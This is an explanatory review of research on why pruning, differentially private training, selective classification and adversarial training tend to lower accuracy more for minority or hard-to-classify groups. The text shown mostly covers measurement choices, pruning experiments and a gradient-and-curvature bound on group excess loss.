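# Why pruning, differential privacy, selective classification and adversarial training often cost minority groups more accuracy

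## Unequal accuracy between groups and how an added cost is measured

A classifier is a model that assigns a label to an input, such as a diagnosis to a chest X-ray, a species to a photograph, or a sentiment to a tweet. Developers often alter a classifier, or the way they train it, to gain something other than accuracy. Pruning removes weights (a neural network's adjustable numbers) or larger parts of the network, so that it needs less memory and computing time. Differentially private training, usually done with DP-SGD, limits each training example's influence on the model and adds random noise, so that the model reveals little about any one person. Selective classification lets a model abstain when its confidence falls below a threshold, which leaves doubtful cases to a human. Adversarial training trains the model on inputs altered, within a fixed limit, to raise its loss as much as possible,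 which makes the model harder for an attacker to fool.

These aims have little in common, but researchers have reported a similar side effect for each. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) found that pruning barely changed overall accuracy but greatly reduced it for a small share of label classes. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) found that private training reduced accuracy most for classes and demographic groups with few training examples. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found that abstention raised average accuracy but widened the gaps between groups, and sometimes lowered accuracy for the worst-performing group. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reported that adversarial training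 increased errors most on classes that were already hard. Researchers call such an effect a disparate impact, meaning that a technique harms one group more than another; they do not use the term in its legal sense.

All four methods can reduce accuracy more for minority groups, but not necessarily for the same reason. The studies are also hard to compare because they differ in what they count as a group and as a loss of accuracy.

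### Training on an average

Training starts from a loss, a number for each example that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The usual choice for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. Standard training looks for the weights that make the average loss over all n training examples as small as possible:

average loss = (1/n) × (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example n)

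The search proceeds in small steps. The gradient of the average loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A gradient step moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the step length. In practice, the computer estimates the gradient from a batch of perhaps a few hundred examples, takes a step, and repeats this with a new batch thousands of times.

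The sum in the formula can be split by group, even though the formula does not refer to groups. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, wrote out the split for a system that scores pupils' science answers. The overall gradient is a weighted sum of the groups' average gradients, where each group's weight is its share of the data. A group with 5% of the examples therefore has a weight of 0.05, against 0.95 for everyone else. Suppose a change to the model's parameters would lower the minority's average loss by 0.50 and raise the majority's by 0.03. The minority's improvement would lower the overall average by 0.025, but the majority's increase would raise it by 0.0285, so training would not make the change, even though the minority would gain far more per example than the majority would lose. The imbalance was greater in the scoring data, where high-scoring answers by English learners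 made up less than 1% of all answers. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, called it representation disparity when the average loss is low but the loss is high for a group with a small share of the data.

Averaging leaves a small group vulnerable, but it does not by itself produce a large accuracy gap. The group's small weight matters much less when the same training step helps both groups. In *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) point out that a minority need not suffer at all if one decision boundary (the set of inputs where the predicted label changes) suits every group. An experiment by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov on handwritten digits comes close to this case. They cut the digit "8" down to 500 of some 54,600 training images, so that a batch of 256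 held two or three of them. Ordinary training still reached 97% accuracy on "8", compared with 99% on "2", which had plenty of examples.

### Where a gap comes from before any technique

Most classifiers have a baseline gap, a difference in accuracy between groups that exists before anyone prunes them or adds privacy. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's expected error into parts:

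group error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make from the available inputs. Variance is the error that comes from which examples happened to be in the training set. Bias is the systematic difference between the typical trained model and the best predictor.

A shortage of examples from a group raises its error mainly through variance, which more data reduces. Chen and colleagues found that a group's error follows a curve of the form α·n^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of training examples from the group. If β is 0.5, quadrupling n halves the first term but doesn't change δ, the floor on the group's error.

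For some groups, even the best possible model makes more errors. Petersen and colleagues discuss a study of chest X-rays in which a model trained only on women still did worse on women than on men for some diseases, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Underrepresentation cannot explain that result, but breast tissue might, because it obscures part of the image. Scarcity mattered too, since the model did worse on each sex when that sex was a minority in the training data than when it trained on that sex alone. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general point that even if the same symptoms lead to the same diagnosis in every group, the best possible predictor will usually be less accurate for a group with more borderline cases. An accuracy gap alone therefore does not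 prove that a model is faulty. Forcing equal error rates in such cases limits overall accuracy, and *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) gives a bound. If no model can get below 20% error on the hard group, any model with equal error rates has an average error of at least 20%.

A different kind of accuracy gap comes from a spurious correlation, a feature that predicts the label in most of the training data but not in some groups. Jones and colleagues give the example of pleural effusion, fluid around the lung. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet. More X-rays of treated patients would not correct the error, because the shortcut works on those images.

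These causes often occur together. The scoring study included few English learners, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the model also associated fluent speakers' phrasing with good answers. Than adds that a model may also be too limited to represent the pattern in one of the groups, which no amount of data can fix. The distinctions matter because a minority group, which supplies a small share of the training data, differs from a hard group, whose examples are difficult to classify at any sample size, and a technique could reduce accuracy for either.

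### What counts as a group

In *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022) compared demographic groups in UTKFace, a collection of face photographs in which 42% of the images are labelled White and 7% are labelled Others. Xu and colleagues compared label classes, such as "cat" and "car", in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with the same number of images in each class. Their result therefore concerns only hard groups, since no class is a minority. Jones and colleagues formed a group from each combination of a label and an attribute, such as patients with fluid around the lung and no chest tube or other support device. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used both label classes and demographic groups.

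A demographic group contains many subpopulations, which are clusters of similar examples that often go unrecorded, perhaps with only one example in the training data. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. Across groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, race, camera position and other findings, accuracy ranged from 80% to 94%, with a one-point difference between men and women. When an algorithm sorted the same test images into 15 clusters, accuracy ranged from 61% to about 90%. Part of that spread comes from the method, because the algorithm used the model's own predictions to form the clusters, and in the worst cluster the model predicted "enlarged" almost every time. The clusters also differed in how common the disease was, which can affect accuracy.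 But the model's ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones, which does not depend on how common the disease is, also varied widely between clusters.

Findings about one kind of group therefore need a separate test before they are applied to another. A technique that lowers accuracy on the class "cat" in balanced data may not lower it for a small ethnic group. A technique that makes predictions much less accurate for rare clusters could leave the average accuracy for men and for women almost unchanged, if both groups contain such clusters in similar numbers.

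### Loss, points and proportions

Tran and colleagues measure the cost of pruning by excess loss, which is a group's average loss after pruning minus its average loss before. They measure unfairness as the largest difference in excess loss between any two groups. They prove their results for loss because it changes smoothly with the weights, which lets them analyze it using each group's gradients and curvature. They report their experiments in accuracy, which can stay the same when loss changes. For example, if the probability of the correct label drops from 0.9 to 0.6 in a two-label task, the cross-entropy loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but the prediction is still correct.

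Most experiments use the accuracy difference, which is one group's accuracy minus another's, or worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Worst-group accuracy does not measure how the other groups do, so it can stay the same while every other group improves and the gap widens.

Even with error rates in hand, there is a choice between subtracting and dividing. Take an invented case in which some technique raises the error of both groups:

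| Group | Error before | Error after | Rise in points | Rise as a proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 5% | 8% | 3 | 60% |
| Minority | 20% | 28% | 8 | 40% |

Suppose a technique raises the majority's error rate from 5% to 8% and the minority's from 20% to 28%. The minority loses more accuracy in percentage points, and the gap between the groups grows from 15 points to 20. But the minority's error grows by a smaller proportion, so the ratio of the two error rates falls from 4 to 3.5. Researchers could therefore report that the technique hurts the minority more or that it hurts the majority more, depending on whether they compare the increases in points or in proportion.

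Epidemiologists know this problem well. *Measuring health disparities* (Moonesinghe and Beckles, 2015) shows that when both rates rise, the gap in points grows while the ratio shrinks if the worse-off group's rise is larger than the other group's rise but smaller than the other group's rise multiplied by the original ratio. In the invented case, the minority's rise of 8 points falls between these limits of 3 and 12 points.

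Absolute and proportional measures can also disagree in published results on the four techniques. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Xu and colleagues, adversarial training raised the error on unaltered "cat" images from 11.3% to 34.8%, and on "car" images from 1.8% to 6.1%. The increase in percentage points was much larger for cats, the harder class (23.5 against 4.3). But the proportional increase was larger for cars, whose error grew by a factor of 3.4, while the error on cats roughly tripled. In the same experiment, the error on "dog", a hard class, rose more than the error on "ship" by both measures.

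Than argues for comparing error rates by their ratio, because a gap of one point is trivial between 51% and 50%, but between 2% and 1% one group has twice the error rate of the other. Than acknowledges that ratios work poorly when both rates are close to zero, where tiny fluctuations produce enormous ratios, and sets a floor below which the comparison no longer counts. The result also depends on whether the ratio is taken of accuracy or of error. In the invented case, the minority's accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, a loss of a tenth, and the majority's falls from 95% to 92%, a loss of about 3%. The minority therefore fares worse by proportional change in accuracy, although the majority fares worse by proportional change in error.

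Percentage points show how many more people in each group get a wrong answer, for example eight more in every hundred in one group and three more in the other. Proportional increases are more useful for asking whether a technique singles out a group or multiplies every group's errors by a similar factor. Moonesinghe and Beckles advise looking at both, and a conclusion that holds on both measures is safer.

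The choice of performance metric can matter as much. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) found that private training for income prediction widened the difference in accuracy between men and women, but did not significantly worsen the difference in AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The pattern was reversed when predicting employment for people with and without impaired vision.

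### The need for an unmodified comparison model

The accuracy gap between groups in a pruned or private model may be just as large without the technique. To find what the technique added, researchers need the same measurements on a model without it. In the digit experiment, the privately trained model was 77% accurate on "8" and 98% accurate on "2", a gap of 21 points. The gap was 2 points under ordinary training, so private training added 19. *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?* (2017) recommends this calculation, called a difference in differences, and keeps the sign of each gap so that a reversal between groups is not mistaken for no change.

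Comparing the two models also helps because noise, the part of the error that no model can avoid, is the same for both. Chen and colleagues note that subtracting one model's error from the other's cancels it. The cancellation is exact for squared error but only approximate for plain error rates, because in their formula the noise term also depends on how often a model agrees with the best predictor.

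The "unmodified" model used for comparison differs by technique. For selective classification, it is the same model with no abstentions. Jones and colleagues add a group-agnostic reference, a hypothetical classifier that distributes its abstentions without regard to group. For private training, the comparison depends on settings such as the learning rate. Demelius and colleagues show that a private model that reuses the ordinary model's settings can have a different accuracy gap between groups than one with its own settings.

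Chance makes an added loss of accuracy harder to measure, especially for small groups. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point will produce models that classify some examples differently, so Hooker and colleagues trained 30 models at each level of pruning and tested whether the gap between a class's accuracy and overall accuracy had changed by more than the variation between runs. Small test sets add further error. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a gender classifier on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces. Their test set of 5,000 kept the same proportions, so it had about 83 darker-skinned faces. With so few, one more mistake lowers the group's accuracy by more than a percentage point, and an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of over four points.

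## Pruning and the predictions a smaller network loses

Developers usually prune a network that already works well. The most common method, magnitude pruning, treats the weights closest to zero as the least important and removes them first:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. Rank its weights by absolute value, so that −0.3 ranks above 0.1.
3. Set the lowest-ranked weights to zero, up to a chosen share.
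4. Usually, retrain the remaining weights for a while, holding the removed ones at zero.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network reaches its target sparsity, the share of weights removed.

At 90% sparsity, one weight in ten remains. Pruning in several rounds helps because the remaining weights can adjust between cuts. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015), repeated pruning shrank AlexNet, an early image classifier, ninefold without a loss of accuracy, while a single large cut shrank it only fivefold.

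Some versions prune during training instead of after it. Biswas (2026), in *Input-Layer Starvation*, writes out a common schedule, in which T is the last pruning step:

sparsity at step t = final sparsity × (1 − (1 − t/T)³)

Halfway through pruning, the network has reached seven-eighths of its final sparsity, which leaves the later steps for recovery. Some implementations restore a removed weight if later training makes it large again.

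Developers must also decide how to spread the cuts across layers. Per-layer pruning removes the same share of weights from every layer. Global pruning ranks all the network's weights together, so a layer with many small weights loses more than a layer with few. This choice can determine whether the pruned network still recognizes some classes at all.

### Why overall accuracy hardly moves

In *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to diagnose diseases from chest X-rays and then pruned them without retraining. Average performance did not fall significantly until they had removed 65% of the weights on one dataset and 60% on another. Over half of the weights were already smaller than 0.01, so setting them to zero changed little. The network, a ResNet-50 with about 25 million weights, had far more capacity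 than the task required.

Ordinary training helps produce these tiny weights. *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm* (Good, Lin and colleagues, 2022) notes that developers often add weight decay, a penalty on large weights that pushes weights towards zero unless the task needs them. Retraining after each cut then repairs much of the remaining damage.

Overall accuracy can also stay flat while accuracy on some classes falls. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, so if accuracy on one class fell from 80% to 40%, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.04 percentage points. Small gains in other classes could cancel that drop.

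### Which classes and images change

In a 2019 study, Hooker and colleagues looked for effects of pruning that average accuracy hides. They compared populations of 30 pruned models, at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% sparsity, with 30 unpruned models. They counted a class as affected if its accuracy relative to the average changed significantly at the 5% level.

They also looked for individual images on which the two populations disagreed. For each image, they compared the label that most of the unpruned models chose with the label that most of the pruned models chose. If the labels differed, they called the image a Pruning Identified Exemplar, or PIE. Whether either label is correct doesn't matter, so an image that only the pruned models classify correctly is also a PIE.

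On ImageNet, both counts rose much faster than overall accuracy fell:

| Sparsity | Overall accuracy | Classes affected (of 1,000) | PIEs (of 50,000 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

The count at 30% sparsity is weak evidence, because a 5% threshold applied to 1,000 classes would flag about 50 of them by chance. Chance cannot explain the counts at higher sparsity. Some affected classes gained relative to the average, but the typical loss was far larger than the typical gain. On CIFAR-10, pruning 90% of the weights significantly affected only two of the ten classes. Hooker and colleagues suspect that the network still had enough weights for such a simple task.

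PIEs were difficult images even before pruning. An unpruned model correctly classified only 40% of the ImageNet PIEs identified at 90% sparsity, compared with 77% of all test images. Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, later found that the unpruned model was much more likely to be uncertain about the equivalent images in a set of celebrity photographs than about the others. This would be expected with a majority vote, since a vote of 16 models to 14 flips far more easily than a unanimous one.

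Hooker and colleagues then asked 85 volunteers to describe 1,230 ImageNet images without knowing which were PIEs. The volunteers judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of PIEs and 9% of other images. They saw several objects in 59% of PIEs and 40% of other images. They found that labeling required choosing between closely related classes, such as two kinds of crab, for 44% of PIEs and 9% of other images. Blur and similar corruption were about equally common in both sets.

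Some of the predictions that pruning changes are therefore no worse in practice. If a photograph shows a canoe and a paddle, switching from one label to the other counts as an error only because ImageNet accepts a single answer. Pruning could lower the measured accuracy on a class full of such photographs even though the smaller network still recognizes both objects.

The results for chest X-rays were different. Holste and colleagues showed six radiologists 240 X-rays, half of them PIEs. The radiologists fully agreed with the given diagnosis for 55% of the PIEs and 57.5% of the rest, and rated the PIEs as slightly harder and of slightly lower quality, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The PIEs differed much more clearly in how rare their diseases were. The five rarest diseases appeared 3 to 15 times as often among PIEs as among other images.

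### Errors by gender and age in CelebA

*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) studied demographic groups instead of label classes. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 (about 11 million weights) to detect blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes. Blond women made up 14% of the training images and blond men only 0.85%. The researchers pruned the network gradually during training and compared errors by the dataset's labels for gender and age.

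At 95% sparsity, overall accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.4%. The table separates false positives (people without blond hair labeled as blond) from false negatives (blond people labeled as not blond). The last column gives the published proportional rises in approximate percentage points.

| Group and type of error | Rate before pruning | Proportional rise | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, false positives | 0.93% | 49.5% | 0.5 |
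| Women, false positives | 4.12% | 6.3% | 0.3 |
| Men, false negatives | 62.65% | 8.4% | 5.3 |
| Women, false negatives | 19.09% | 40.3% | 7.7 |
| Men, all errors | 2.37% | 24.5% | 0.6 |
| Women, all errors | 7.15% | 24.7% | 1.8 |

The study emphasizes the first two rows and links the jump in men's false positives to the scarcity of blond men. But false positives happen to men who are not blond, and CelebA has plenty of them. Errors on blond men can only be false negatives. The unpruned model already missed 63% of blond men, and pruning raised that rate by about 5 percentage points. It raised the rate for blond women, who are far more common, by nearly 8 points. Total error rose by almost the same proportion for both sexes, but by about three times as many percentage points for women. The figures for gender therefore show that pruning redistributed errors, but not that it harmed the rarest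 group most.

The results for age fit the usual account better. Errors rose by 36% for older people, the smaller age group in CelebA, and by 21% for younger people. Both groups had started with similar error rates, so the rate for older people also rose more in percentage points, by about 2.1 compared with 1.1. Older men had the largest proportional increase in errors, at 49%, and their false positives doubled. Errors for young men rose by 8%.

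### Small ethnic groups and rare diseases

Pruning can raise accuracy for a majority group while lowering it for a minority, as Tran and colleagues found when they pruned a ResNet-18 trained on the UTKFace photographs. Averaged over ten repetitions, accuracy on White faces (42% of the data) held steady as sparsity rose, and even increased at the highest levels. Accuracy on "Others" (7%) started much lower and dropped sharply. The gap widened similarly in a VGG-19 network. The researchers explain the gap using a bound on each group's excess loss.

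The result is harder to apply to other tasks because the network was predicting ethnicity, so each demographic group was also a label class. If a pruned network assigned more of its doubtful cases to the largest class, accuracy on White faces would rise and accuracy on "Others" would fall, which is the observed pattern. Iofinova and colleagues saw a similar shift in CelebA, where networks predicted the rarer value of each attribute less often than it occurred. The average ratio of predicted to actual cases fell from 0.90 without pruning to 0.81 at 99.5% sparsity. In a task such as estimating age, every ethnic group would contain every label, so a shift towards the most common label need not favour White faces. "Others" is also a catch-all category, which probably makes it a hard group as well as a small one.

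The medical studies cover a wider range of group sizes, from diseases with fewer than 100 training chest X-rays to diseases with tens of thousands. Holste and colleagues recorded the sparsity at which the model first lost 20% of its average precision on each disease, a score for how well it ranks X-rays with the disease above those without it. Rarer diseases generally reached that loss at lower sparsity. The rank correlation between a disease's frequency and this sparsity was 0.61 on one dataset and 0.93 on the other, where 1 would mean identical rankings. At 95% sparsity, rarer diseases had also lost a larger proportion of their original score, with a correlation of 0.75 on both datasets.

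Part of the pattern at 95% probably comes from how average precision works. A model that ranks images at random gets an average precision about equal to the share of images with the condition. In one of the test sets, 38% of the X-rays carry the label "No Finding", so the score for that class can hardly drop below 0.38. The rarest condition appears in about 0.3% of the images, so its score can fall almost to zero. When heavy pruning brings a network close to random ranking, rare diseases will show a larger proportional loss even if the network has become equally worse at detecting every disease.

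Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, checked whether the pattern depends on magnitude pruning. They used one of the same X-ray datasets and a set of skin-lesion photographs, two types of network, and four rules for choosing which weights to remove. Under every rule, performance fell earlier and further on rarer classes, with some exceptions. They suggest, but did not directly test, that a network learns common diseases through many overlapping features and rare ones through only a few, so pruning is more likely to remove something the network needs to recognize a rare disease.

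The damage varied a great deal. SNIP, a rule that keeps the weights with the greatest estimated effect on the loss, preserved accuracy on rare classes best and sometimes improved it at low sparsity. Magnitude pruning did well at first and then collapsed. However, unlike the magnitude-pruned networks, the SNIP networks were trained after pruning. Khalid and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison therefore mixes the effect of the pruning rule with that of the later training.

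### When pruning widens gaps and when it narrows them

Pruning can also treat classes unequally when they all have the same number of examples. Good and colleagues studied this using recall, the share of a class's examples that the model labels correctly. They measured how far each class stands from the average:

relative gap = (class recall − overall accuracy) / overall accuracy

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 80%, with 90% recall on class X and 70% on class Y. Pruning lowers its accuracy to 60%, with 70% recall on X and 50% on Y. Each class is still 10 points from the average, but those 10 points have grown from 12.5% to 16.7% of the model's accuracy. If there are only two classes, the model now does no better on Y than random guessing.

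For each network, they then fitted a straight line through the classes' relative gaps before and after pruning. A slope above 1 means that strong classes moved further above the average and weak ones further below it, which they call intensification. A slope below 1 means that the classes moved closer together. These are their averages for magnitude pruning, with retraining, of 30 ResNet-56 networks on CIFAR-10:

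| Sparsity | Slope | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.93 | 89.7% |
| 75% | 0.95 | 89.3% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 88.1% |
| 95% | 1.24 | 85.8% |
| 98% | 1.79 | 78.7% |

Moderate pruning made accuracy slightly more equal across classes, and only heavy pruning made it less equal. Dividing by a falling average inflates the slope a little, but if the gaps in percentage points had stayed the same, this would have produced a slope of only about 1.14 at 98% sparsity. The sparsity at which inequality began to grow also depended on the task. On MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, accuracy was more equal across classes even at 90% sparsity, and gaps clearly widened only at 98%. At high sparsity, intensification was generally greater in smaller networks than in larger ones, and greater on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, than on datasets with ten.

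Lower average accuracy does not produce this effect by itself. When Good and colleagues removed half of the weights at random, accuracy fell to about 65%, but a class's position before pruning had almost no bearing on its position afterwards. They also ranked weights by a combination of size and estimated effect on the loss. At 98% sparsity, this method gave a slope of 1.55 and an accuracy of 81.8%, both better than magnitude pruning. The classes were equal in size, so these results concern hard classes rather than minority ones.

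Some evidence suggests that pruning can also help rare classes. *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (2026) used pruning to counter imbalance during contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent similar images in similar ways. Pruning raised overall accuracy on three image collections and generally narrowed the gap between the most common fifth of classes and the rarest fifth.

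### How much depends on the pruning recipe

Iofinova and colleagues later studied pruning on CelebA, using global pruning and a longer training schedule. Their ResNet-18 predicted all 40 attributes at once, and its average accuracy rose from 90.4% without pruning to 91.5% at 98% sparsity. They attribute the difference from Hooker and colleagues' 2020 results to better pruning and training.

They also measured bias amplification, which is how far a model exaggerates a link between an attribute and a group. For example, if women are 80% of the people who wear earrings in the test photographs but 85% of those the model labels as wearing them, the amplification is 0.05. Amplification increased only slightly up to 90–95% sparsity and more noticeably beyond that. Choosing a new decision threshold for each attribute, without using group information, almost eliminated it at up to 90% sparsity. Networks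 that learned a single attribute, as in the 2020 study, already had high bias amplification before pruning, and pruning barely changed it.

These results show that a network can lose over 90% of its weights without much change in how it links attributes to gender or age. They do not directly contradict the earlier error rates, because bias amplification is different from a group's loss of accuracy.

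Biswas traced an extreme case to pruning every layer by the same fraction. The network was a small detector for attacks on internet-connected devices, which sorted traffic into 34 classes. Removing 80% of the weights from every layer cut accuracy by 16 points and seriously damaged 17 classes. Macro-F1, a score that counts every class equally, halved from 0.54 to 0.27. The first layer had only 192 weights, and pruning left 38, which cut off almost half of the layer's filters from the input. When Biswas left that layer unpruned, or used global pruning at the same overall sparsity, macro-F1 fell by only about 0.01. The same fault is unlikely to explain the results on photographs, because the first layers of those networks have thousands of weights and the standard software leaves them unpruned.

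The evidence is also narrow, because most of the experiments used convolutional networks with at most a few tens of millions of weights and the same few public image collections. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) tests transformers, a newer type of image network, by removing whole layers and retraining only the final classifier. On six datasets with uneven class sizes, accuracy exceeded macro-F1 by 9.2 points before any pruning, because the classifier was trained only briefly and favoured common classes. The difference was 12.3 points after eight removals, and further removals hardly changed it.

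## Why removed weights cost groups unequally: gradients, curvature and capacity

Researchers give two main explanations for why pruning lowers accuracy more for some groups than for others. The first concerns the shape of each group's loss. A small change in the weights can raise the loss steeply for one group and hardly at all for another. The second concerns capacity. A network may use its least important weights for rare cases, so pruning removes what it has learned about those cases first.

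### A bound on a group's excess loss

Tran and colleagues worked out the explanation based on the shape of the loss. Let d be the list of changes that pruning makes to the weights. If a weight of 0.02 goes to zero, its entry in d is −0.02, and a weight that stays the same has an entry of zero. Let g be the group gradient, the average gradient of the loss over one group's examples. Let H be the group's Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how quickly the gradient itself changes as the weights move. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point from its derivatives at that point, then gives:

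excess loss = g·d + ½ d·Hd + higher-order terms

The term g·d is the sum of each weight's gradient entry times that weight's change. The second term corrects for curvature, and the remaining terms are small when d is short.

Two standard inequalities turn this into a bound. The product g·d cannot exceed the length of g times the length of d, and it reaches that value only if both point in the same direction. Similarly, d·Hd cannot exceed λ times the squared length of d, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of H. This is the curvature in the direction in which the group's loss bends upwards most sharply. Therefore:

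excess loss ≤ |g| × |d| + ½ λ |d|² + higher-order terms

All groups share one network, so |d| is the same for each, and only the gradient norm |g| and the curvature λ differ. Suppose pruning moves the weights a distance of 0.5. For a group with a gradient norm of 0.1 and a curvature of 0.4, the first two terms add up to 0.10. For a group with a gradient norm of 0.9 and a curvature of 1.6, they add up to 0.65.

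### Errors and doubtful predictions

Larger prediction errors tend to lengthen a group's gradient. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient for one example is the error (the predicted probability minus the correct answer) multiplied by the prediction's sensitivity to each weight. If a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, the size of the error is 0.05. At a probability of 0.4, it is 0.6, and with equal sensitivity the gradient is 12 times as long. In the UTKFace experiments, less accurate groups had longer gradients. Large errors don't always produce a long group gradient, because the gradients of individual examples can cancel out. If half of a group's examples favor increasing a weight and the other half favor decreasing it by the same amount, that weight's entry in the group gradient is zero, however large the errors are.

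Curvature depends on doubt as well as error. For a classifier with two labels, Tran and colleagues proved that a group's largest curvature is at most the average of this quantity over its examples, where p is the predicted probability:

p(1 − p) × sensitivity² + error × curvature of the prediction

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but 0.09 when p is 0.9 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A group with many examples near the decision boundary can therefore have high curvature regardless of its size. A small change in the weights can push these examples across the boundary.

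LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found another difference that might raise curvature. When they adapted pretrained image and text models to data with spurious correlations, the minority group within a class almost always had more widely spread features (the numbers that a network's last layer receives) than the majority group, even with balanced classes. Wider spread would make predictions more sensitive to the last layer's weights. However, the group with the widest spread was not always the least accurate.

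On UTKFace, small groups also tended to have low accuracy, large gradients and high curvature, so the experiments cannot isolate the effect of any one of these properties.

### Two groups at a minimum

Group size affects gradients because training minimizes an average. At a minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero, but each group's own gradient need not be. The group gradients only have to cancel out when weighted by the groups' shares of the data. If the majority supplies 90% of the examples and the minority 10%:

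0.9 × majority gradient + 0.1 × minority gradient = 0

minority gradient = −9 × majority gradient

The minority's gradient is nine times as long as the majority's and points in the opposite direction. Ignoring curvature, any small change in the weights therefore changes the minority's loss nine times as much, in the opposite direction. For example, if pruning lowers the majority's loss by 0.01, it raises the minority's by 0.09. Pruning can also have the reverse effect, and the average loss stays the same either way. A long gradient therefore makes a group sensitive to pruning but doesn't determine whether its loss rises or falls.

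Curvature can determine which group pruning harms more. At a minimum of the average loss, no small change to the weights can lower that loss, so curvature tends to raise group losses, and it raises them more for groups with higher curvature along the direction of pruning. Curvature matters more as pruning becomes heavier, because doubling the distance the weights move doubles the gradient term but quadruples the curvature term. This might be why Good and colleagues found that moderate pruning slightly narrowed the gaps between CIFAR-10 classes while heavy pruning widened them, although they did not measure curvature.

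The choice of which weights to remove can also determine which group loses accuracy. *FairPrune* (2022) describes a method for pruning models that diagnose skin diseases. It estimates how much removing each weight would increase each group's loss as ½hw², where w is the weight and h is the second derivative of the group's loss with respect to it. The method then removes weights that matter a lot to the better-served group and little to the other, which narrows the accuracy gap by lowering the better-served group's accuracy.

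### Where the bound falls short

An upper bound limits how much a group's loss can rise, but it does not predict the actual change. In the example with a bound of 0.65, the group's loss could rise by that much, or it could fall. Tran and colleagues' bound grows for every group as sparsity rises, yet their networks' accuracy on White faces held steady and then improved.

The expansion is also reliable only over short distances, and pruning moves the weights a long way. Suppose pruning removes ten million weights, each of size 0.01. This moves the weights a distance of 0.01 times the square root of ten million, or about 32. A training step with a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient of length 1 moves them 0.1. Over a distance about 300 times as long, the higher-order terms could outweigh the gradient and curvature terms. Retraining then moves the remaining weights too.

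Tran and colleagues state their result on group size for any two groups in a dataset, but they assume in their proof that the dataset contains only those two. With three groups, the smallest can have the shortest gradient. If the groups supply 50%, 30% and 20% of the data, their gradients for a single weight could be 3, −5 and 0, which sum to zero when weighted by group size.

An experiment supports a link between group size and gradients when there are more than two groups. Researchers divided UTKFace into nine age groups and repeated the images from one group up to 20 times. With enough repetition, that group had the smallest gradient norm of the nine. They measured gradients at the end of training, but not the damage from pruning. Repetition also adds no new faces, so it gives a group more weight in training without making it more varied.

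Real networks may not reach the minimum of the loss that the argument requires. UTKFace has similar numbers of men and women, so their gradients should be about equally long at that minimum, but the gradient for men was longer until the researchers repeated enough images of men. Good and colleagues ranked weights by a rule that combines a weight's size with its estimated effect on the loss. At a minimum, the gradient of the full training loss, including weight decay, would be zero, and this rule would match magnitude pruning exactly. The two rules gave different results in their experiments, so the gradient, at least as they computed it, was not zero.

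When a network fits all its training data, its errors are close to zero for every group, and so is p(1 − p), which leaves little gradient or curvature to compare. Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, trained a network to detect lung consolidation, among other conditions, on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.996 for both men and women on the training images, but only 0.68 for men and 0.69 for women on about 45,000 other images. The Taylor bound also applies to new images, where errors remain, but the argument about group size applies only to the training data, because only the gradients on that data have to cancel out.

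### The capacity explanation

When a model is too limited to represent one group's patterns, minimizing average error tends to reduce error only for the other groups, as Than argues. Pruning could create such a limit, and a larger or better-designed model could remove it.

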